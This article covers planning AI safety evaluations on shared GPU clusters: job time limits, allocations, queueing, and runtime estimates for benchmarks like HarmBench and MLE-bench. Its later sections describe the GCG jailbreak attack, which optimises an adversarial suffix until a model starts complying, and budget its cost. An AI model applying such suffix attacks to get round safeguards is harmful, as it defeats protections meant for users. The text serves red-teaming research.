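# Safety evaluations of large models under compute and time limits on shared clusters

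## What stops a safety evaluation before it is finished?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does harmful things, whether people can get it to do them, or whether it has dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these evaluations. Researchers without their own machines often use a shared cluster, a large collection of linked computers that many research groups take turns using, with limits on how much each group may use and for how long.

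Four kinds of limit can end an evaluation early, and each leaves a different gap in the results. A timeout can cut off one attempt at one test item, the job limit can end a whole run, the project can use up its allocation of computing time, or a deadline can arrive.

### Evaluations and clusters

An evaluation runs one or more models through one or more tests, each of which is a list of items. An item may be a single harmful request, which the model answers once, or a task such as finding a hidden file on a practice server, where the model works as an agent, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A model's output varies between attempts, so researchers often repeat each item several times. The total amount of work is therefore models × items × attempts per item, which grows quickly.

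An evaluation harness is the software that runs an evaluation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes one called Inspect. A researcher supplies it with a dataset of items, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that marks them. The scorer may just look for the right text in the output. When no fixed text can identify a right answer, a second language model, called the judge, reads the answer and decides whether the model being tested complied. Running the judge also takes computing time.

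Take a small invented example. A team wants to know whether one model can break into practice servers. There are 40 tasks and the model gets five attempts at each, so 200 attempts in all. The model fills four GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the calculation in modern AI. An attempt takes 12 minutes on average, scoring included, and the team runs one attempt at a time. The evaluation then needs 40 hours of wall-clock time, meaning time on an ordinary clock. It also needs 160 GPU-hours, since a GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour. (Real teams run many attempts side by side, and real tests differ enormously in length.)

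To run a program on a cluster, a user submits a job, which consists of a script and a request for a number of GPUs for a set time. A scheduler, often Slurm, queues the job and starts it when enough machines are free. *How Isambard works*, by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), describes this arrangement for the centre's clusters, including Isambard-AI. Each node, or separate computer, in Isambard-AI has four GPUs, so a job that requests four GPUs fills one node.

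The allocation is the total computing time that a project receives for a period. BriCS measures it in node-hours and counts jobs that use part of a node in proportion, so one GPU running for one hour uses a quarter of a node-hour. The example uses 40 node-hours.

### The same evaluation, stopped four ways

Agents can get stuck and commands can hang indefinitely, so UK AISI's *Setting Limits* advises researchers to cap each attempt at an open-ended task by time, messages, turns, money or tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). One of its examples allows 15 minutes per attempt and three minutes per command. Suppose the team adopts the 15-minute limit, and on one attempt the model is taking an approach that would succeed after 25 minutes. The harness stops the attempt at 15 minutes and scores whatever output exists. UK AISI warns that this score is nearly always "incorrect".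 The results file lists all 200 attempts as scored, so the team can't tell from it that this one would have succeeded with ten more minutes.

Part of the 15 minutes may also be spent waiting, for instance for a free connection to a busy model. Inspect has a separate working-time limit that excludes such waits. Because it can undercount working time, UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well, such as 30 minutes on the clock for a working limit of ten minutes.

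The job limit applies to the whole run and is 24 hours on Isambard-AI. If the team submits all 200 attempts as one job, the scheduler ends the job at that limit, with 120 attempts complete. A harness that takes the tasks in order will have finished all five attempts at 24 tasks and started none of the other 16. According to the University of Manchester's *Short Jobs and Time Limits (Slurm)*, the system first sends the program a signal to shut down, then kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. Some programs use the signal to save their work, but most simply exit, and the user may find an incomplete, empty or corrupt output file. The 120 finished attempts are therefore safe only if the harness wrote each one to disk as it finished.

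Eindhoven University of Technology tells its users that when a job reaches its time limit, the log has a line with the words "DUE TO TIME LIMIT" and Slurm lists the job's state as TIMEOUT. A harness timeout, by contrast, applies to a single unfinished attempt and counts it as a failure, while a Slurm timeout leaves most of the missing attempts with no score.

If the project has only 30 node-hours left, a 24-hour job completes 120 attempts and leaves six node-hours. The remaining 80 attempts need 16 hours, but BriCS does not start a job unless the balance covers all the time requested, even if the job is likely to use less. The team can request six hours and complete another 30 attempts, which leaves no computing time for the last 50, or ten whole tasks. With a balance of 20 node-hours, a 24-hour job would never start, but a 20-hour job would start and complete 100 attempts. BriCS lets running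 jobs continue when the budget runs out.

Other operators are more lenient when a project exceeds its allocation. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, projects on Frontier, a very large American supercomputer, may still run jobs after using up their allocation. Those jobs wait longer because the scheduler treats them as though they had joined the queue 30 days later than they did, or 365 days later once the project has used more than 125% of its allocation. Jobs that crash through the user's own error also count against the allocation, so a harness that fails after ten hours on one node uses up ten node-hours.

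The reporting deadline can also stop an evaluation. Say the team submits its first 24-hour job at nine on Monday morning and must report at five on Friday afternoon. The job waits 30 hours in the queue and runs from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon. A second job, for the last 80 attempts, waits in the queue until five on Friday morning and has completed 60 of them when the report is due, so four tasks are missing. The allocation was ample and the second job had used half of its 24-hour limit, but the team's GPUs ran for only 36 of the 104 hours before the deadline.

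Operators seldom make exceptions for deadlines like this, and some of their rules create further deadlines. On Isambard, a project loses any node-hours it has not used by its end date, so a team that saves its allocation for a large final evaluation may lose it if the queue is too long. Manchester's scheduler refuses a job whose requested time would run into planned maintenance, but users can avoid this by requesting less time. Teams can sometimes run work sooner by using more node-hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* describes a small pool of Isambard-AI nodes for urgent interactive work, charged at one and a half times the normal rate and available for at most eight hours. The example evaluation could complete 40 attempts there for 12 node-hours, though BriCS forbids large volumes of routine work in the pool.

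### What real clusters allow

Job limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred. King's College London's *Scheduler policy* limits GPU jobs to 48 hours and each user to eight Nvidia A100 GPUs at once. Users whose programs cannot save and resume may apply for longer. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich allows two days and up to eight GPUs per job, according to its *5. Slurm*, and Aalborg University's *Setting a time limit* gives 12 hours for its AI-LAB cluster. The University of Florida's *SLURM Partition Limits* allows 14 days on the part of its HiPerGator cluster with Nvidia B200 GPUs, but only 12 hours for GPU jobs that users start through its web portal.

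An evaluation can be stopped early if the user forgets to request a run time, because the cluster then applies its default limit. LRZ's default is one hour, enough for five of the example's attempts. Florida's is ten minutes, which is too short for an average attempt.

Clusters often limit more than how long a job can run. The University of Pittsburgh's *Job Limits & QoS* allows GPU jobs of up to six days, but it also caps the number of GPUs a research group may hold, and the cap shrinks as jobs get longer. For H200s, the cap is four GPUs in jobs of up to one day, two in jobs of up to three days, and one in longer jobs. The example evaluation needs four GPUs for 40 hours, so it cannot run as a single job on H200s. It can on A100s, where the cap for jobs of one to three days is 12 or more. Pittsburgh's yearly ceiling of 300,000 GPU-hours per group matters far less, since a group that kept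 four H200s busy all year would use about 35,000.

Frontier gives larger jobs longer time limits, the reverse of the usual pattern. Jobs on 184 or more nodes may run for 12 hours, jobs on 92 to 183 nodes for six, and smaller jobs for two. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility says this is because the US Department of Energy, which owns the machine, requires much of its use to come from very large jobs. A Frontier node contains eight GPUs, so an evaluation of one model can easily be small enough to get the two-hour limit. The example evaluation would complete two of its 40 tasks in that time. A separate queue allows jobs of up to 64 nodes to run for 24 hours, but each user can run only one at a time.

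The table assumes four GPUs of the same speed on every cluster and a harness that saves each result. Each date is when the operator's page showed the rule.

| Cluster | Longest GPU job | Date | Attempts completed in one job, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, up to 91 nodes (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility) | 2 hours; 24 in the separate queue | 5 June 2026 | 10; 120 |
| AI-LAB (Aalborg University) | 12 hours | 17 November 2025 | 60 |
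| Isambard-AI (BriCS) | 24 hours | 13 September 2026 | 120 |
| CREATE (King's College London) | 48 hours | 28 July 2026 | 200 |
| AI Systems (LRZ) | 2 days | 29 April 2026 | 200 |
| CSF3 (University of Manchester) | 4 days | 3 November 2025 | 200 |
| Pittsburgh's GPU cluster (University of Pittsburgh) | 6 days; 1 day for four H200s | 13 August 2026 | 200; 120 on H200s |
| HiPerGator, B200 GPUs (University of Florida) | 14 days | 28 July 2026 | 200 |

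### Why operators set limits

*The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* (Aalto Scientific Computing, 2026) explains how the staff of Triton, Aalto University's cluster in Finland, think about capping each user's GPUs. Some users complain that their cap stops them from using idle GPUs. Others complain that their jobs cannot start because every GPU is busy. Raising the cap helps the first group but makes it harder for the second to start jobs.

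Long jobs make the conflict worse. On a quiet day, one user can fill the cluster with them without wasting anything at the time, because nobody else is waiting. But jobs on Triton may last three or five days, so anyone who arrives the next morning finds the GPUs taken for most of a week. Triton's "fair share" system lowers the priority of people who have recently used a lot of resources (the effect halves every 14 days), but jobs that are already running keep their GPUs.

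Aalto describes a cap that targets the combination of many GPUs and many hours. Slurm can add up, over all running jobs, the GPUs multiplied by the hours, and refuse to start a job that would push the sum over a ceiling:

$$\sum_{j} g_j \, h_j \le C$$

Here $g_j$ is the number of GPUs that job $j$ holds and $h_j$ is the number of hours it may still run. With a ceiling $C$ of 120 GPU-hours, a user could run one single-GPU job for five days or thirty such jobs at once for four hours each. The example would not start, because it requests 4 × 40 = 160 GPU-hours. A request for 30 hours would reach the ceiling exactly and would complete 150 attempts. The sum falls as a job runs, so after ten hours that job would count for 80 GPU-hours and the same user could start another job of 40 GPU-hours.

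Aalto Scientific Computing does not want to ban long jobs outright, because beginners need them until they learn to save and resume their work. It also turns down requests to clear machines for a conference deadline, because its Triton cluster is meant for general use.

BriCS also says its 24-hour limit lets engineers install security patches regularly without killing anyone's work, and that a job running for days without saving would lose everything in a breakdown. Nearly all these arguments are against holding machines continuously rather than using a lot of time in total, and BriCS expects longer work to save its state and continue in a new job. This works quite well for an evaluation of 200 separate 12-minute attempts but badly for a single 30-hour agent attempt, because the harness must then save the attempt partway through, including the state of the practice server and everything the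 agent has done so far.

### Preemption, and why short requests start sooner

A job may also be preempted, meaning that it ends before its limit because something more urgent needs the machine. According to *Preemption*, by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, Slurm cancels the preempted job, puts it back in the queue, or suspends it and resumes it later, depending on the cluster's settings. Operators can give the job a grace period to save its work, but the default is zero seconds.

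Users accept the risk of eviction because preemptible time is discounted, free or plentiful. King's lets anyone use idle nodes that other groups have bought, until the owners want them back. Pittsburgh doesn't charge for preemptible jobs and exempts them from its GPU caps, so a team with no allocation left could still run part of its evaluation. TACC's *Running Jobs* describes a discounted queue on the Texas Advanced Computing Center's Frontera machine, where the scheduler may cancel a job at any time after its first hour. The University of Utah tells its users that a job's length raises its chance of eviction more than anything else does. In the example, an evicted job loses at most the attempt in progress, provided the harness saves as it goes.

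Short jobs also have an advantage in the ordinary queue. When a large job is next in line, the scheduler has to collect free nodes for it, and some stand idle while the others finish their current work. Slurm fills these gaps with smaller jobs that will end before the large one starts, which is called backfilling. It uses the time each user requests to decide which jobs fit. If a node is free for the next six hours, a 24-hour request cannot use it, but a five-hour request can, and would complete 25 of the example's attempts. TACC therefore advises users who need two hours to request two, not 24. Requesting too little time is risky, because the scheduler ends the job at the requested time even if the cluster would have allowed more. Manchester tells users who are unsure to overestimate. Very short jobs can be charged for time they don't use. TACC charges every job for at least 15 minutes,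 so a team that submitted each 12-minute attempt as its own job would be charged for 50 hours of machine time instead of 40.

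## How much computing time do different safety tests take?

Safety tests differ too much in computing time for a team planning a real evaluation to assume the 12 minutes per attempt used in the invented example. A small model usually answers 250 harmless questions in under ten minutes, while one full run of a test of machine-learning engineering reserves 1,800 GPU-hours. A team can roughly estimate how much time its own test will take from the amount of text the model will write, the speed of the hardware and the time spent on everything else.

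### The parts of a runtime

A language model writes one token after another, and in many tests this writing takes up most of the time. A rough estimate of the wall-clock time $T$ is therefore

$$T \approx \frac{N \times k \times L}{r} + T_{\text{load}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{tools}}$$

$N$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the average number of tokens in an answer. The speed $r$ is the total number of tokens per second that the hardware generates across all parallel answers. The other terms are the time to load the model, judge the answers and run any tools. If the judge runs while the model is still generating answers, the terms overlap and the total is smaller. The formula leaves out the time to read the prompts, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt together and reads a short prompt almost instantly.

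HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 400 items. If a model answers each item once with 512 tokens, it writes 204,800 tokens. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, may use 16,000 tokens per item, or 6.4 million in total, about 31 times as many. At an assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second, the short answers take under two minutes and the long ones 53 minutes. With five attempts per item, the times rise to about nine minutes and almost four and a half hours.

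A figure like 512 is usually a maximum, and many answers are much shorter. A refusal may take a single sentence, so a model that refuses nearly everything can finish a static test sooner than one that complies. Adaptive attacks, however, often take longest on the models that resist best, because many of these attacks stop as soon as they succeed.

Some test items require the model to answer more than once. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models diagnose psychiatric patients before they have enough information. In one version, the model sees the whole clinical note and answers once, so with 1,048 cases and at most 512 tokens per answer, it writes no more than 537,000 tokens. In another, it sees the note in up to five instalments and can ask for more information after each, which could bring the total to 2.7 million tokens.

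The time it takes to load a model is easy to forget. A 140 GB model takes two minutes and 20 seconds to load from a disk that reads 1 GB per second, which is longer than the 400 short answers took in the example above. If a team splits its work into many small jobs, each job has to load the model again.

The judge can be a larger model than those being tested. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares defences against attacks on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The judge for its HarmBench tests has 13 billion. The judge for XSTest, a set of harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse, runs on a company's servers, and waiting for its verdicts often took up most of the time. A job that holds GPUs while it waits still uses up its allocation.

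Defences can also slow a test down. Tran and colleagues timed one small model on the plain HarmBench requests, using a single H200 GPU and generating one answer at a time. The unprotected model took 35 seconds. It took 39 seconds with the defence they propose and 102 seconds with SaP, an older defence that solves an optimisation problem while the model generates its answer. For SaP, a runtime estimate based on the unprotected model would have been too low by a factor of almost three.

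### Why large models cost more

Software commonly stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory for the parameters alone. A GPU with 80 GB can't hold them, so the team has to spread the model over several GPUs. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and fits on one.

Two 80 GB GPUs would leave only 20 GB for everything besides the weights, including the memory needed for each answer in progress. A 70-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3 stores about a third of a megabyte for every token it has read or written, so an answer of 512 tokens takes up 0.17 GB and one of 16,000 tokens takes up 5.2 GB. Four GPUs have 180 GB left after the weights. Ignoring the prompts, that is enough for all 400 short HarmBench answers at once but for only 34 of the long ones. Long answers therefore take more computing time per token, because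 fewer of them can share the hardware and $r$ falls.

Larger models also write more slowly, because a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from its memory for each token. Suppose the memory delivers 3,000 GB per second. An 8-billion-parameter model on one such GPU can write a single answer at no more than 188 tokens per second (3,000 GB per second ÷ 16 GB of weights). A 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs can write at most 86 (12,000 ÷ 140). The larger model is less than half as fast and uses four times as many GPUs, so each token takes almost nine times as many GPU-hours, which is the ratio of the two models' sizes.

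These speeds are for generating one answer at a time. When a GPU generates many answers in parallel, it fetches the weights once for all of them and the total speed rises steeply, so a test harness that sends items one by one leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused.

Extra GPUs can reduce the wall-clock time of a test. Reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, take about eight minutes to score a standard set of answers at 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes at 70 billion. The time rises less than fourfold for a model almost nine times as large, presumably because the larger models ran on more GPUs. Parameter count can also be a poor guide to running time. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, so they need memory for all of them but can write about as fast as a much smaller model.

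Attacks that compute gradients need even more memory. A gradient measures how the model's output would shift if its input changed slightly, and to calculate it the GPU has to keep intermediate results from every layer of the model. Training also uses gradients, so its memory use gives a rough idea of what these attacks need. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), one form of adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand attacks, peaked at about 25 GB for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 51 GB for one with 3 billion, or eight to nine times the size of the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports peaks of about 86 GB for ordinary training, which is too much for an 80 GB GPU, and 28 GB for a method that avoids this kind of gradient calculation.

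An attack should need less than this because it doesn't change the weights or store anything for updating them. But it needs direct access to the weights, so a team usually can't run it through a company's API (a service that runs the model remotely), which normally returns text but not gradients.

### Measured times for static tests and attacks

Tran and colleagues ran most of their tests on two H200 GPUs. Their static test used 80 of HarmBench's 400 requests, in versions produced by nine attack methods. They also ran an adaptive attack and tested one model on 1,120 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm.

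Three other papers give times for different hardware. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives the time for a whole set of evaluations on one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), including a judge that runs remotely. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) gives times for attacks on HarmBench, including two that use only prompts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives the time for its most demanding robustness test, a gradient-guided attack on reward models.

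| Test | Parameters | GPUs | Wall-clock time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 questions | 1.5 to 9 billion | two H200s | usually under 10 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| HarmBench, static | 1.5 billion (Qwen2) | two H200s | 6–20 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| HarmBench, static | 8 billion (Ministral) | two H200s | 6–15 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| HarmBench, static | 7 billion (Llama 2) | two H200s | 30–54 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
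| HarmBench, static | 9 billion (Gemma 2) | two H200s | 30–40 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| WildGuardMix, 1,120 prompts | 1.5 billion (Qwen2) | two H200s | 10–30 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| HarmBench, adaptive attack | 1.5 to 9 billion | two H200s | 30–40 minutes | Tran and colleagues |
| HarmBench, prompt-only attacks | 8 billion, among others | one L40S | 30–60 minutes | *Risk Under Pressure* |
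| Full set of evaluations, one checkpoint | 1.7 billion and two other sizes (Qwen3) | workstation with four Pro 6000s | 1–2 hours | *Safety Mid-Training* |
| Gradient-guided attack, up to 512 steps | 3 billion | one H100 | about 24 hours | *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* |

Nearly every test in the table takes between a few minutes and two hours. Size explains little of the variation in time among these small models. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, took several times as long on the static HarmBench test as Ministral, with 8 billion. Tran and colleagues don't explain the gap, but longer answers or a design that needs more memory per token could produce it.

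The static HarmBench times seem to cover only running the attack prompts on the model, not producing them. Several of the nine attack methods compute gradients, and producing their prompts can take far longer than running them. A static test takes little computing time partly because someone else may already have produced the prompts. It is also less realistic, because the attacks are no longer adapted to the model under test.

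The time for an adaptive attack depends on how long the team lets it run. The 30 to 40 minutes in the table are for one configuration, which took no longer than the static test on Llama 2. Attacks also differ in how much computation they need to succeed, which *Risk Under Pressure* measures as the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been through safety training, the two prompt-only attacks needed 9 and 11 trillion operations, and a gradient-based one needed 59 trillion. All three eventually succeeded on every request, so a table of attack success rates would not show that the gradient-based attack needed at least five times as much computation as either of the others.

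The 24-hour attack is the only entry that would take a full day on one GPU. Training the same reward models to resist attacks took about nine hours on four H100s, or 36 GPU-hours, so testing one of them used about two-thirds as much computing time as training it.

Half-hour runs also add up quickly when a team compares several versions of a model. Tran and colleagues tested each of their four models without a defence and with seven different ones. They ran the four defences that involve learning five times each and the other configurations once, which makes 24 runs per model. For Gemma 2, the static test, the adaptive attack and XSTest together take up to 90 minutes per run. All 24 runs would therefore take up to 36 hours on two GPUs, or 72 GPU-hours, for one model of modest size. Checking that the defences had not damaged the models' general knowledge and mathematics took another one to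 three hours per model and defence, longer than any of the safety tests.

Testing a model repeatedly during training can take as long as the training itself. In *Safety Mid-Training*, one reinforcement-learning run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 10 to 13 hours. Running the full set of evaluations on ten checkpoints from that run would take another 10 to 20 hours.

Presacan and colleagues logged 95.4 hours for all their final runs, some on A100 GPUs and some through companies' APIs. If each of their nine models ran once under each of four sets of instructions, the average is about 2.7 hours per run, or less if the total includes repeats. At the assumed 2,000 tokens per second, generating the answers in a single-answer run would take less than five minutes. Slower hardware, hidden reasoning and waits for an API could all contribute to the difference, so estimates based on an assumed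 speed may be unreliable. The 95.4 hours also exclude failed runs, debugging and prompt development, which used computing time that the team didn't log.

Large static tests can take a lot of computing time. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tests a model on 42 scenarios, most of them about general ability. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, HELM took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model. The models at the top of that range had about 175 billion parameters.

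### Agent tests

An agent's runtime is harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take. An agent also reads much more than it writes, because the model needs the record of everything that has happened so far before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the record after 50 steps is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1.275 million tokens. Software can save and reuse the results of earlier reading, which avoids most of the repeated work, but a team has to check that its setup does this.

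The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine models run on nine agent benchmarks for coding, web navigation, scientific tasks and customer service. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Costs varied widely. Running one agent on all the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

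Much of that range comes from the choice of model, but the scaffold also matters. A scaffold is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and determines when to call it. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of them, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A team can therefore estimate the cost of its own test from another team's bill only if it uses the same model, scaffold and limits.

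The $40,000 paid for a single round. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter more for agents than for short answers, because an agent that succeeds once may well fail the next time. On τ-bench, a customer-service test the article uses as an example, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Faults in the test environment also raise the cost. They affected roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and a team may have to repeat some of those runs to get a valid result.

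The dollar cost of such a test is a poor measure of the computing it would use on a shared cluster, because a company's API price covers more than computing. Tests in which the agent itself trains models can be measured in GPU-hours. RE-Bench, by the research organisation METR, has seven research-engineering tasks and gives an agent up to eight hours and one to six H100 GPUs for each. According to the same article, one pass needs between 56 and 336 GPU-hours, depending on how many GPUs the tasks use.

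OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model. The agent gets 24 hours for each competition on one A10, a much weaker GPU than an H100, so a run reserves 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours. Including the fees for o1-preview, the OpenAI model in the article's example, one run costs about $5,500. Three runs for each of six models would cost close to $100,000.

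Those 1,800 GPU-hours cover only the agent's experiments. A team that runs the agent's model on its own cluster needs extra GPU-hours for the model, and the number depends on how it schedules the attempts. In the MLE-bench example, o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in a full run. Suppose a different model, running on four GPUs, used as many. If the team ran the 75 attempts one after another and kept the model loaded throughout, it would reserve 4 × 1,800 = 7,200 extra GPU-hours, and the model would be idle for most of them while the experiments ran. If the team ran all 75 attempts at once, the model would have to write an average of only 174 tokens per second across all of them, and it would need 4 × 24 = 96 extra GPU-hours. However, the team would then need 75 GPUs at the same time for the experiments.

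In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with 12 hours on an A10 GPU for each. That makes 240 GPU-hours, or about $360 at the article's rate of $1.50 per hour. The model's API fees add about $8,000 and the judge's another $1,320, so GPU time is a small part of the total cost.

These agent benchmarks all measure capability, not whether a model does harmful things. RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench still inform safety decisions, because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. The leaderboard's coding and web navigation tests are less directly relevant to safety, but they measure skills that an agent could also use to do harm. Tests of hacking skill are more closely linked to harm, and the computing time they take depends heavily on the token budget that a team allows.

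Static tests with short answers take the least computing time. The HarmBench run on Gemma 2 takes at most 1.3 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for the gradient-guided attack on a 3-billion-parameter model and at least 56 for one pass of RE-Bench. The timed models are small, however. If computing time rises in proportion to model size, the same HarmBench run on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten GPU-hours, or under three hours on four GPUs. The gradient-guided attack would take about 560 GPU-hours, or nearly six days on those four GPUs, if it fits in their memory. Even the HarmBench run could take more than 300 GPU-hours on a reasoning model of that size that generates 31 times as many tokens.

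## Will an evaluation fit, and how can one that does not be split?

A team can tell whether an evaluation will fit on its cluster with three short calculations, one each for the job limit, the allocation and the deadline. Splitting the work into several jobs usually keeps each one within the job limit. It doesn't reduce the total computing time, so a team whose evaluation exceeds its allocation has to make the evaluation smaller or find more computing time.

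### Three checks

Let $u$ be the longest piece of work that the team can't interrupt without losing it, $s$ the time a job needs to start up (mostly to load the model) and $J$ the job limit. The whole evaluation needs $G$ GPU-hours and the allocation has $A$ left. The team can use $p$ GPUs at once, expects to queue for a time $q$ and has a time $D$ until its deadline. The evaluation fits if

$$u + s < J, \qquad G \le A, \qquad \frac{G}{p} + q \le D$$

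The first check applies to the longest single piece of work, however long the whole evaluation is. The hypothetical evaluation of 200 attempts on practice servers needs 40 hours, but its longest piece is one attempt, which the team capped at 15 minutes. It passes even on Frontier, where small jobs may run for only two hours, as long as the harness saves each result and a new job can resume from there. The job limit rules out only work that the team can neither divide nor save partway through.

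Some agent tests exceed a cluster's job limit only by the few minutes needed for loading. MLE-bench's 24-hour attempts take up all of Isambard-AI's job limit, and PaperBench's 12-hour attempts take up all of the limit on Aalborg's AI-LAB. Running fewer competitions or papers wouldn't help, because even one attempt plus loading is too long for a single job.

The third check is slightly optimistic, since it assumes that all the GPUs start together and stay busy until the end. It is most useful when rearranged to give the number of GPUs the team needs:

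$$p \ge \frac{G}{D - q}$$

### A gradient attack on 400 requests

Take GCG, a gradient-based attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and changes the suffix step by step until the model is likely to start complying. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t$ is an opening that agrees to help, each step tries to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

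where $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that opening.

Suppose each step of the attack takes 1.3 seconds on one GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the attack runs for 500 steps. Each request then takes 650 seconds, so HarmBench's 400 requests need 72 GPU-hours, or three days on one GPU. Four GPUs, each running its own copy of the model on 100 requests, would finish in 18 hours, which fits within a single 24-hour job.

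Suppose the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 70 billion, the total is 72.2 × 70/8, or about 632 GPU-hours. The model fills a node of four GPUs, so the node would be busy for 158 hours, nearly seven times the job limit on Isambard-AI. But each request takes only 24 minutes, so the attack passes the first check. The table shows several ways to run it, assuming the model takes two minutes and 20 seconds to load.

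| Arrangement | Nodes in use at once | Wall-clock time, without queueing | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven jobs in a row, up to 24 hours each | 1 | 158 hours | 158 |
| Two series of jobs side by side, 200 requests each | 2 | 79 hours | 158 |
| Seven jobs at once, 57 or 58 requests each | 7 | 23 hours | 158 |
| 20 jobs of 20 requests | 7 | 24 hours | 159 |
| 400 jobs of one request | 7 | 25 hours | 174 |

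Running on more nodes shortens the wait and uses almost no more of the allocation. Very small jobs use more of it because each job has to load the model. With one request per job, loading takes almost 16 node-hours, about a tenth of the total.

Queueing widens the gap between the arrangements. If every job waits 30 hours, as the first one did in the invented example, running the seven jobs in a row takes 368 hours, more than two weeks. The same jobs queued side by side take 53 hours, provided seven nodes become free at about the same time.

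The report is due in 104 hours, and queueing will take 30 of them. That leaves 74 hours for 632 GPU-hours of work, so the team needs at least nine GPUs. A cap of eight GPUs per user, like the one at King's College London, would make the report five hours late, while three nodes would finish it with 21 hours to spare. With either arrangement, a team with 30 node-hours left in its allocation could complete only about 75 of the 400 requests.

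### How far to trust the estimate

The speed of 1.3 seconds per step and the number of steps are both assumptions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports a slower speed of 20 minutes per request for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. At that speed, 400 requests take 133 GPU-hours. If time grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,333 GPU-hours, or fourteen 24-hour jobs in a row instead of seven. Newer GPUs and better software can probably account for this difference, but a team that copies a speed from a paper could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

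The proportional rule also gives only a rough first estimate. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, roughly in proportion to its size, but four GPUs that share a model also spend time exchanging intermediate results. GCG tests many candidate suffixes at every step, and the memory left after loading the model determines how many it can test in parallel. A large model that nearly fills its GPUs may therefore be slower than the rule predicts. A large model may instead be faster than predicted if the small model left much of its GPU idle.

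It is safer to budget for the full number of steps even if each attack stops once it succeeds, because attacks that fail still run to the end. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 37.5% of the requests for Llama 2 70B. At that rate, 250 of the 400 requests would run for all 500 steps, and the attack would take at least 395 of the 632 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded on 5.5% of requests against a model they had trained to resist it, which would leave 378 requests running for all 500 steps.

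Repeating an evaluation multiplies the GPU-hours it needs. Mazeika and colleagues make the model answer deterministically, so the same attack prompt always gets the same answer, and a useful repeat means rerunning the attack from a different random start. Three runs on the large model would take 1,896 GPU-hours. Adding a 20% reserve for crashes and faulty runs would bring that to 2,275 GPU-hours, or 569 node-hours, and the team would need eight nodes to meet the same deadline. The 20% is a guess, which the team can replace with its own failure rate after running some jobs.

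### A timed pilot

A short trial run replaces most of these assumptions with measurements. It should use the largest model in the evaluation, with the same GPUs, software and settings as the real run. A trial on the 8-billion-parameter model would find bugs in the script, but it wouldn't show whether the 70-billion-parameter model leaves enough memory for gradients. Mazeika and colleagues report results for GCG on Llama 2 70B but not on Qwen 72B or Mixtral 8x7B. For those two models, they report no results for any of the six attacks that optimise a suffix against the tested model itself, perhaps because of cost or memory.

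The pilot doesn't have to complete many attacks, because each step on a given request takes about the same time. On four GPUs, the example's large model takes 2.8 seconds per step, so 20 steps on each of 40 requests would take 38 minutes, plus loading time. The team should also run at least one request from start to finish, including the judge, to check that every stage works and to time the stages other than the attack.

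The choice of requests for a pilot matters because they differ in length. Of HarmBench's 400 text requests, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a passage of context that the model has to process. Mazeika and colleagues gave their version of GCG an option to store the results of earlier processing, which they say greatly speeds up the requests with context. Without this option, a pilot on short requests alone could badly underestimate the total running time.

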